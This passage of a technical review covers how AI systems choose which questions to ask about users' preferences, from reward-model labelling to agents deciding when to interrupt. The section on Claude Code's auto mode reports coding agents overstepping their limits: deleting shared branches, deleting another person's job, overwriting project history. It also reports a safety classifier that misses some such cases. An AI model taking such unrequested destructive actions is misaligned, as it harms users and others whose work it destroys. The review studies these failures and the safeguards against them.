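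Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic's dataset, choosing 50 comparisons at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear reward function on top of it. Their method predicted preferences more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well at first, but its gains then slowed. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and later caught up.

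They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models, used as judges, gave higher average scores to the responses picked by Zhao and Jun's method than to those picked by any rival method. But the advantage over D-optimal design was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

Ranking every pair correctly is a questionable aim if the labels are for improving a policy. When two responses differ by 0.1 units, annotators choose the better one only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Settling that pair on its own would take over a thousand labels, yet choosing wrongly would lose only 0.1 units. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one. But they also say it is still an open question how a reward model's accuracy affects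 the language model trained on it.

### Close calls or clear differences

For DPO, pairs with an obvious winner may be more useful than close calls. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) had 30 language models respond to about 60,000 prompts, and compared ways of choosing two of the 30 responses to each prompt for labeling. Another language model labeled the pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column of scores averages four benchmarks, and the second comes from a benchmark for reward models.

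| Responses chosen for comparison | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose winner is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are both likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be good and one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One from a large model and one from a small model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

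Choosing the most uncertain response pairs gave a worse DPO-trained model than choosing pairs at random. The two methods that looked for large gaps in quality between responses did much better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave a better model than training on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think pairs with large gaps give the model a clearer signal than pairs of similarly good responses.

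The last row suggests that this isn't mainly a matter of learning what people value. That method assumes the large model's response is better without asking anyone, yet it had the highest average for DPO. Asking for a label that everyone can predict has almost no information gain. Such pairs probably help because they give the model examples of good and bad responses. The same method produced by far the worst reward model, which had to judge responses from many sources.

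Other work favours harder comparisons. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs in which DPO implies similar rewards for the two responses, treating a small gap as a sign that the pair is difficult for the model. These pairs trained better reward models and policies than pairs chosen by rival methods. But the method selects from existing preference datasets, so it mainly saves training time. The results don't show that developers should spend their labelling budget on difficult pairs.

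### When random selection is hard to beat

Random selection takes almost no computation, so a more complicated method has to improve the model enough to justify the extra. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method in online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses and learning from comparisons between them. The method first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks from these the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The researchers used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and other AI models supplied the labels and judged the results.

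Training on random pairs gave the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. When GPT-5 was the judge, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of the time, while the one trained on selected pairs won 49.0%, so it was no better than the starting model. The selection method also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round instead of 9.

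Selecting pairs did sometimes prevent serious failures. In one run with a weak judge, the model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 test prompts, even as its win rate rose above 70%. On the harmlessness task, the smallest Gemma model lost 10 to 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges when it learned from random pairs, and almost nothing when it learned from selected ones. But a Llama model showed the opposite on a different task, losing 9 points with selected pairs and gaining 1 with random pairs. There were only three runs per combination, so one failed run could explain either result.

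Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because the responses come from the model being trained. The questions are therefore already about behaviour the model is likely to produce, so a selection method has less to add. They tested only one method, which resembles neither the trace criterion nor Zhao and Jun's rule, and they say much larger models might behave differently.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the most favourable result, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger model to imitate human choices. Their system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and uses its uncertainty about rewards to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as standard training with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect the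 advantage to grow to a factor of 1,000 at 1 million labels.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the whole system's tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its labels on the starting model's responses, while the new one kept collecting them on the current model's responses. The new method also made a small change to the training rule, which stopped performance from collapsing. A version that picked two of the current model's 16 responses at random, without using uncertainty, still outperformed the standard method.

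### After the model has changed

Labels on the starting model's responses become less useful as training changes the model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on those responses wouldn't solve this problem. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so it fits best where it has the most data. If all the data comes from the starting model, the reward model may be wrong about the trained model's responses.

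Their solution is to retrain the reward model while the language model is being trained, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current model's behaviour. If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to give each of the two responses in a pair, that comparison counts nine times. This requires no new labels and improved the final policy on a summarization task and a chatbot task. It works less well when the starting model rarely gave the responses that the current model prefers, because a few labels then get most of the weight. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training when the reward model keeps adapting to the current model's responses.

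The trace criterion can have the same problem. Han and colleagues' proofs assume that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the best policy. Enough labels of any sufficiently varied kind will then lead to that policy. But they acknowledge that the assumption may hold only roughly for large neural networks, in which case the choice of comparisons also affects where the remaining errors fall. The penalty for drifting limits the harm from these errors, and developers can label a new batch once the model has changed.

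Reusing the labels for a different model is riskier. In the example with length and formality, suppose the developers later train a second model whose responses vary in formality but hardly in length. For this model, the labels chosen by the trace criterion score 11.01, while an even split still scores 2.02. The choice that saved 40% of the labels for the first model makes the data less than a fifth as efficient for the second. If the developers had known they would train both, they could have averaged the two models' *I* matrices before choosing. The two features would then have had equal weight, and the trace criterion would have split the comparisons evenly, as D-optimal design does.

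## When an AI agent should interrupt its user

An agent working for one person can't collect thousands of labels before it starts, and at each step it has to decide whether to carry on or stop and ask. In principle, it should ask when the EVSI of the best available question outweighs the burden of asking. Calculating EVSI requires a probability for each thing the user might want. Chajewska and colleagues could estimate these probabilities from earlier interviews, but most everyday requests come with no such data, so Dong and colleagues have the language model supply them.

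### From a vague request to a number

In one of their tasks, the agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and has to pick one of three new flights. It can ask questions first. At each turn, it takes these steps:

1. It lists the user's possible intents. For flights, these are possible attitudes to features such as the price, the airline and the number of stops.
2. It prompts the language model to give each intent a probability, and works out the expected reward of the best action.
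3. The model proposes closed questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the chance of each answer.
5. The agent adds each imagined answer to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and works out what the best action would then be worth.
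6. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the asking cost. If the best question scores above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The method needs no extra training. It does need closed questions, because the agent couldn't list every possible answer to an open one.

### Results in four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains. Two were versions of Twenty Questions. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1 unit. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10 units. The third domain was the flight task, and the fourth was online shopping with details removed from the requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

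They compared it with four simpler rules: ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when it has enough information, or keep asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a mixed-stakes game that combined animals and diseases. Each score is the total for ten animals and one diagnosis, minus the penalties for all the questions.

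| Rule | Animals identified | Diseases identified | Score at asking cost 0.01 | Score at asking cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when it knows enough | 68% | 53% | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| 20 questions (10 for a disease) | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| EVSI | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.07 |

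Dong and colleagues emphasize that, at the lower penalty per question (0.01), EVSI scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Always asking 20 questions scored slightly higher than EVSI, because the penalty was so small that the agent might as well ask nearly all of them. At 0.05, asking 20 questions incurred a large penalty, and EVSI had the best score. A developer who knew the penalty could have found a good fixed number of questions by trial and error, but the EVSI agent did well at both penalties without tuning.

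Dong and colleagues report that EVSI matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 units. The largest gain was with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at an asking cost of 0.05. At costs of 0.10 and 0.20, the same model scored 0.90 and 0.96 units below the best baseline, and at 0.20 it would have scored higher by asking nothing. Dong and colleagues also seem to count small shortfalls as ties. In the shopping task at 0.05, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with EVSI and 0.54 with no questions. The benefit was clearer in the flight task, where GPT-4.1 chose as well after an average of 1.5 questions as it did after a fixed four.

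Newer models have replaced both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current agents would do.

### Why a confidence threshold can't reflect the stakes

A confidence threshold is the obvious alternative, and many earlier systems used one. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, and a wrong action loses *L* units compared with the right one. An answer that settled the matter would gain (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If the asking cost is *c*, asking can be worthwhile only when

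$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With an asking cost of 0.05, the agent should ask if it is less than 95% sure about an animal worth 1 unit, or less than 99.5% sure about a diagnosis worth 10. For the old files, where deleting something the user needs loses 1,008 units, an asking cost of 0.5 puts the limit at 99.95%. The agent there was 99.9% sure that deletion was right, so it should ask, but an agent with a 90% threshold would delete the files without asking. A developer could set a new threshold for every task, but would need to know the loss and the asking cost, and would then have most of what is needed to calculate EVSI.

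An agent's confidence also doesn't show whether another question would help. Dong and colleagues give an example from each game, both with an asking cost of 0.05. In the animal game, the EVSI agent was only 55% confident in "alpaca" after eight questions, but it stopped because its best next question was worth no more than the asking cost. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued until question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The EVSI agent asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation.

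The animal game isn't typical. The threshold agent asked an average of 8.5 questions about animals, fewer than the EVSI agent's 11.8. It stopped when its stated confidence reached 90%, but it was right only 59% of the time. Overconfidence probably explains much of its poor score, so a better-calibrated model might narrow the gap with the EVSI agent.

An earlier experiment with a simulated car tested a similar comparison on people. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the car learned in advance how to drive for many kinds of user. On the road, it kept a probability for each kind and scored possible questions at every moment, such as "slow down or move right?". It asked the most valuable question if its score was above a threshold. For example, the car might be stuck behind a slower one when it was unclear whether its user liked to overtake.

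Twenty-two people answered the car's questions during five drives with each of three methods. The car's average speed differed from the user's preferred speed by 7.9% with value-based questions, 14.7% when the car asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action, and 11.3% when it asked at random times. Participants agreed more strongly that the value-based questions came at important decision points.

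The uncertainty-based method asked 10.3 questions on average, and 8.5 of them repeated the question it had just asked. The car was still uncertain after the answer, so it asked again. The value-based method never did this, because a second identical answer would rarely have changed what the car did.

Myers and colleagues assumed that people answer instantly, which is hard to do in traffic. They suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give the person time to answer.

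### Training an agent to judge its own questions

EVSI assumes that the agent will make the best possible use of an answer, but language models don't always do so. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated traveller who wants "the same airline logo on every plane". An untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed. The trained version understood from the same answer that the user wanted to fly with one airline throughout, and found a suitable trip.

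Huang and colleagues therefore measure a question's value for the particular agent that will hear the answer. If *h* is the conversation so far, *z* is the information to ask for and *π* is the agent's policy, the value of the question is

$$g_\pi(h, z) = Q^\pi(h, z) - V^\pi(h)$$

Here *Q* is the expected result if the agent asks about *z* and then continues, and *V* is the expected result if it continues without asking now, though it may choose to ask something later. Unlike EVSI, this value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, because an agent may misuse the answer.

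CLEAT estimates this difference by running the same conversation several times:

1. It pauses at a point where the agent could ask something, and lists up to six pieces of missing information.
2. It runs the rest of the task five times with the same simulated user. The agent carries on as normal in two runs and first asks a question that looks valuable in two more. In the last run, it asks a different question, which CLEAT picks without regard to predicted value.
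3. A small network, the controller, learns to predict how much better the runs with a question turned out. The agent learns from the same results.
4. CLEAT repeats the process with the improved agent, since a question can become more or less useful as the agent's skills change.

The fifth run provides coverage. Without it, a controller that wrongly rated a question as worthless would collect little evidence about that question, and the mistake could persist. CLEAT also corrects for the uneven sampling, so the agent doesn't learn to favour a question just because the controller often chose it. Coverage applies only during training. In use, the controller asks for the information with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue.

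Starting from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried. In a travel-planning task, it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best rival. It correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarifying 84.0% of the time, against 77.5%.

Huang and colleagues also compared a targeted criterion with a generic one. When choosing which questions to try during training, they replaced the predicted value with an estimate of information gain. The final agent did worse in all six settings they tested. In two of them, airline and telecoms customer service, it did worse than an agent trained with no guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

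They also tested a simplified form of Dong and colleagues' idea, in which an untrained model predicts its chance of success if it asks and if it acts. This raised the travel score from 26.7% to 49.2% but lowered the score in a guessing game called Telepathy from 49.1% to 39.0%. The Telepathy result shows that an agent can do badly by trusting its own estimates, although the test didn't use the full EVSI calculation and Qwen3-4B is a weak model.

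CLEAT requires the same user, with the same hidden goal, to go through the same task five times, which no real user would tolerate. Another language model played the users in both training and testing. It is unknown whether the trained agent would do as well with people, who may answer vaguely or change their minds. Dong and colleagues also did not test their method on live users.

### Probabilities from a prompt

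Dong and colleagues checked whether their models' probabilities were realistic and found them reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. But they checked only how often the model's most probable answer was right, which couldn't show whether the model gave sensible probabilities to the less likely intents. Those probabilities matter in a case like the old files, where the unlikely intent makes the question valuable.

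A second problem comes from the fifth step of the method. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs after each answer must average out to its beliefs before the question. Nothing forces a language model to respect this when a prompt asks it for new probabilities. Suppose it says there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cheapest flight. The agent then considers an irrelevant question, and the model raises its estimate to 80% after an imagined "yes" and 70% after an imagined "no". If the two answers are equally likely and a correct choice is worth 1 unit, the question appears to be worth 0.15 units. Its real value is zero. The model has simply become more confident as the conversation got longer. (The numbers are invented, but overconfidence of this kind would make an agent ask pointless questions.)

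The agent also needs to know how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues supplied those values in their games, but an agent tidying a folder would have to guess them, and different models may guess very differently. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) gave 11 open models the same arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a stated purpose. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. For one combination of argument and purpose, three models gave "yes" a probability of at least 97%, while all three Qwen models put it at or near zero. The study was about open-ended interviews with no particular decision to make, so it didn't test EVSI, but it suggests that a developer who lets the model judge what is worth asking will get different questions after switching models.

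### How much a question costs the user

The penalty for asking a question is usually a guess as well. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty, 0.05, to every question. This makes a correct diagnosis worth 200 questions in their game, but they did not ask patients whether they agreed with that ratio. Myers and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the car asked about as many questions as they wanted. Huang and colleagues set the penalty at zero unless a benchmark specified one, so their agent will ask even for a tiny gain. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform penalty is a simplification. They add that questions can intrude on privacy, for example by asking about symptoms, and that users should be free to decline them.

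The most detailed figures on how people respond to a real agent's requests come from Anthropic, which published them about its own product alongside an argument for changing it. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests.

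In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that wouldn't explain the decline.

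The decline makes later answers less informative. In the old files example, suppose the user refuses permission to delete the files 17% of the time if they need them and 3% of the time if they don't. The EVSI of asking is then 0.11 units, compared with 0.71 for a user who is right 90% of the time. If the first rate falls to 5%, the EVSI is zero, because a refusal is so likely to be accidental that an agent treating it purely as evidence would still expect deletion to be better. (A real agent should obey the refusal anyway, because a permission request also gives the user a veto.) A fixed penalty for asking can account for the user's time, but not for the chance that an unnecessary question makes the answer to the next important one less reliable.

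Many users avoid the questions. Anthropic reports that 62% have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. According to a summary by CFA UK, an investment professionals' body, Anthropic's earlier autonomy study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be changing how they supervise it rather than giving up supervision.

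People reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out a whole approach, so there is more in it to disagree with, and one answer can settle many later actions. This fits the case for asking fewer questions with more at stake, but doesn't prove it, because plans and single commands differ in other ways too. Permission requests are also an imperfect stand-in for questions about what the user wants, and these figures don't measure how quickly people tire of such questions.

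### What developers now do

Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ask less often. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". A separate classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting permission. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

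Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions the classifier should stop. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases, one short question would have been a small interruption compared with the possible loss.

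In a test on Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

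OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec leaves more to the assistant's judgement, advising it to ask about actions that depend on assumptions about the user's intent. This covers cases that a check for dangerous commands would miss. For example, booking a flight that lands after the user's meeting destroys nothing and breaks no security rule, so whether the agent asks about the meeting first depends on its own estimate of how useful the answer would be.

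## Questions that pay off only together or in later tasks

An agent that uses EVSI usually compares what it would do now with what it would do after one more answer in the same task. This comparison can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only together with another answer, or helps a little in each of many later tasks. Decision theorists call a rule myopic if it ignores what comes after the next answer or after the present task.

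### Two questions that are worthless alone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is booking a weekend away for its user. The usual hotel is a safe choice with a reward of 5. A hike between mountain huts has a reward of 9 if the user enjoys long walks and doesn't mind sleeping in a dormitory, and 0 if either condition fails. The agent gives each condition a 50% chance and thinks they are independent. The hike's expected reward is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the agent would book the hotel if it asked nothing.

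If the agent asks only about long walks, the hike is worth 4.5 if the user says yes and 0 if the user says no. Both are less than the hotel's 5, so the agent books the hotel either way and the question's EVSI is 0. The same is true of the question about dormitories. But an agent that knew both answers would book the hike a quarter of the time and the hotel otherwise, for an average of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6, so the two answers together are worth 1 unit.

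An agent that asks only when a single question's EVSI exceeds the burden of asking it will never start, however small that burden is. The stopping rule in the prenatal-testing system would at least reveal the problem, because it is based on the total EVPI, which is 1 unit here. But that system then picks the question with the highest EVSI, and every question's EVSI is 0.

If the user dislikes long walks, the answer about dormitories can't matter, so the agent skips that question. It therefore asks 1.5 questions on average. If each question reduces the gain by *c*, this plan gains 1 − 1.5*c* on average and is worthwhile as long as *c* is below about 0.67. Asking both questions at once would be worthwhile only if *c* were below 0.5.

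Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this pattern to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1984 that information may not have diminishing returns. Unreliable answers can have the same property. In the example of the old files, one answer from a user who is right 60% of the time was worth nothing, but two independent answers of that quality are worth about 0.04 units, because two yeses would make the agent archive the files.

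Each question about the weekend gives a full bit of information, so an agent that scores questions by information gain won't miss them. But the question about photographs of the sea or of mountains gets the same score, so the agent can't tell from the scores which questions belong together.

Sometimes a better question solves the problem. The agent could ask whether the user would prefer the hike or the usual hotel, and that single answer is worth 1 unit. This works only if the agent has thought of the hike as an option and the user can imagine it well enough to judge it.

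### Planning the whole conversation

Boutilier proposed planning the entire sequence of questions instead of choosing one at a time. His model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe acting over several steps without seeing everything that matters. It has three parts:

- The hidden state is the user's reward function, which stays the same throughout.
- The agent can ask a question or make a final decision. A question has a cost and produces an answer, which may be wrong. A final decision ends the process and earns its expected reward.
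- The agent's beliefs about the reward function, which change with each answer, determine what it does next.

The value of being in belief state *b* is then the value of the best thing to do next, whether that is deciding or asking:

$$V^*(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a EU(a, b),\;\; \max_q \big[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_y P(y)\, V^*(b_y)\big]\Big\}$$

Here *γ* is a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. The formula differs from EVSI only in that *V*\* on the right-hand side lets the agent ask again after an answer, whereas EVSI assumes that it acts immediately.

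In the weekend example, suppose each question subtracts 0.2 from the total value and *γ* is 1. After a "yes" about long walks, asking about dormitories is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.8. After a "no", the agent books the hotel, which is worth 5. So asking the first question is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.7, which is more than the 5 from booking the hotel straight away.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. The first six form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the agent doesn't know which two. The agent can choose one of six even gambles, each between two neighbours, or a safe seventh outcome worth 0.7–0.8. Even if one answer revealed that the user likes outcome 6, two pairs would still be possible, and the better gamble would be worth about 0.73, just below the safe outcome's average of 0.75. A myopic agent therefore asks nothing and takes the safe outcome.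 With two or three well-chosen questions, the agent could identify the right pair and take a gamble worth about 0.95, and each question carries a penalty of only 0.02.

The equation is hard to solve. A person's value for each outcome can be any number in a range, so the agent's beliefs are a distribution over a continuous space with one dimension per outcome. The usual methods for solving POMDPs are designed for a finite number of states. The questions are continuous too, because a standard gamble can use any probability. Each answer can also split every piece of the distribution in two, which leaves up to 2<sup>*t*</sup> pieces after *t* questions.

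Boutilier did most of the computation in advance by training a simple formula to estimate the value of each kind of question from the agent's beliefs. In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each step took almost eight times as long. Once trained, the system could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. But the estimates were rough, and Boutilier reports that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the seven-outcome example, it sometimes kept asking questions after it had enough information to decide.

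Faster computers help only up to a point, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With 100 yes-or-no questions available, planning three questions ahead can mean considering about 8 million combinations of questions and answers. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates some of the possible continuations rather than all of them. The method plans ahead, but it scores a sequence of questions by how much uncertainty it removes, whether or not that uncertainty affects a decision.

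Planning ahead can also matter when questions are chosen by a generic criterion such as information gain. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated game of Twenty Questions in which GPT-5 suggested the questions. The question with the most immediate information gain was not always the one that led to the most information over two to five questions. They were the same question more often later in the game.

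How much a myopic rule loses depends partly on how preferences are related. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), which covers systems that start with no knowledge of a new user, argues that the loss was small in its tests because one answer also changed the system's predictions about other preferences. In the weekend example, if 70% of people who enjoy long walks don't mind dormitories, a "yes" about walks makes the hike worth 6.3, so the first question has value on its own. According to the paper, myopic rules are likely to do worse when the system can ask very few questions, when a few preferences matter far more than the rest, or when it models the relationships between preferences poorly.

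### Answers that help in many later tasks

An assistant that works for the same person for months can reuse an answer many times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a travel-booking agent that doesn't know which seat its user prefers. Asking reduces the user's benefit by 0.15 units, and knowing the answer increases it by 0.05 per flight booking. Asking therefore loses 0.10 on any single booking, so an agent that considers only the current task never asks, however many flights it books. If it asked once, the user would break even after three bookings and be 0.05 ahead after four.

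Wang and colleagues therefore value a preference *m* by its expected effect on all the tasks still to come:

$$\text{Value}(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \Delta U(\tau_k; m)\Big] - C(m)$$

Here Δ*U* is how much knowing *m* would improve a later task *τ<sub>k</sub>*, and *C* is the user's effort plus the risk of disclosing something personal. The user bears *C* once, while the benefits add up across tasks. The criterion still targets decisions, but over a whole series of tasks.

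Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, estimates this value in four steps:

1. A language model looks at the list of things the agent could know about a user and picks up to ten that are missing.
2. The model estimates how often each kind of task will come up.
3. The agent's own planning program works through three sample tasks of each kind and measures how much knowing each preference would improve its choices.
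4. The agent subtracts the cost and asks the question with the best value per unit of asking cost. It recalculates after every answer, and stops when no question has a positive value or it has used up its budget for that interaction.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with 16 kinds of task, including booking flights, choosing restaurants, buying gifts and arranging meetings. Each simulated user has 27 attributes, and roughly half are unknown to the agent at the start. Some attributes, such as favourite colour, never affect any task. The table shows results for 180 users over ten tasks. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and the net score subtracts penalties for asking questions.

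| Rule | Questions per user | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model thinks is most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.631 |
| Ask if it pays in the current task | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Best possible, with the answers and future tasks known | 2.1 | 7.058 |

Asking everything led to the best choices of any practical rule in the table, but the burden of the questions outweighed the improvement, so users would have been better off if the agent had asked nothing. If the benefit per task stayed the same, asking everything would overtake asking nothing after about 24 tasks, though it would still waste effort on questions about favourite colours. Under the rule that relied on a language model's judgement, the agent also learned every irrelevant attribute that it didn't already know.

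Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth learning, and that the agent had the budget to ask about, were worth learning only because it could reuse them in later tasks. The agent learned 5.1% of these preferences with the rule based only on the current task and 80.3% with Active Preference Acquisition.

The effect on the overall score was much smaller. Over ten tasks, the new method scored 0.091 units higher than the current-task rule, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A cruder rule that ranked questions by their largest effect on any kind of task, ignoring how often the answer would be used, scored 6.683 with the same spending on questions. Over 20 tasks, among the 120 users with at least one preference that depended on reuse, the new method scored significantly higher than the current-task rule, by 0.263 units.

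Learning more of these preferences isn't always better, either. The best possible plan learned only 44.9% of them over 20 tasks, but gained more from them than Active Preference Acquisition did from its 80.3%. Over ten tasks, 39% of the questions the new method asked had no effect on any task, compared with 3% under the best plan. The language model's forecast didn't help, since the score was practically unchanged when Wang and colleagues instead assumed that every kind of task was equally likely.

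The best plan also never asked about any of these preferences before the first task that used it. It beat the current-task rule because it counted later uses when deciding whether to ask, so an agent can account for reuse without asking people about tasks that haven't come up.

All the users and tasks were synthetic, and one small language model, Qwen3-8B, did all the forecasting. The simulated users answered clearly and never changed their minds. The score weights every task equally, so a perfect takeaway order counts as much as a perfect conference trip.

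### When nobody knows what the later decisions will be

Wang and colleagues' agent has a list of the kinds of task it might face. An agent without such a list couldn't predict which answers would be useful. The main argument for generic learning is that such an agent should learn as much as it can about all preferences, since any of them might matter one day.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because some information can be more useful than other information even when the decision is unknown. De Lima and Yang compare asking a job candidate whether they would move to another city with asking whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can give one bit, but the first is plainly worth more to a recruiter, even one with no specific job in mind. De Lima and Yang don't think EVSI fits such open-ended interviews either, since it needs a stated decision. They also don't favour a fixed list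 of topics, which would miss surprises such as a candidate's past work at NASA. Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it can't rank questions about unrelated preferences.

The economist Joshua Gans has proved a result that seems to support generic learning more strongly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, considers a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Its developers may care more about missed cases than about false alarms. They can build this into the training, by penalizing missed cases more heavily, or they can train the model to give accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. In the second approach, doctors treat a patient if the probability of disease is above

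$$\tau = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed case}}$$

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, *τ* is 20%. The two approaches would lead to the same decisions if the model had unlimited data and capacity. But both are limited, and Gans shows that weighting errors by how bad they are during training can reduce how much the model is rewarded for telling cases apart. In an invented example, ordinary training sorts patients into two equal groups with risks of 2% and 22%, while weighted training produces groups with risks of 8% and 16%. The average risk is 12% in both cases, but the second model puts no one above the threshold, and no later adjustment can recover the lost distinction. Under Gans's assumptions, the model trained without preferences is at least as good for every possible decision about the outcome.

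The proof needs several assumptions:

- The outcome has only two possible values, although an appendix extends the result in part.
- Building in preferences must reduce the benefit of telling cases apart. With the standard way of weighting errors, this depends on how developers scale the weights, and with some scales the effect can reverse.
- One of the two trained models must be at least as informative as the other for every decision.
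- People must be able to turn a probability into the best decision without effort. Gans cites radiologists who overrode an AI system's well-calibrated predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. If using the probabilities takes enough effort, building in the preferences can be better.

The third assumption does not hold for most choices between questions. Both of Gans's models predict the same outcome, but an agent that can ask about either the files or the photographs is choosing what to learn about, and neither answer is more useful for every decision. The theorem also concerns how developers train predictors, not what a system should ask people.

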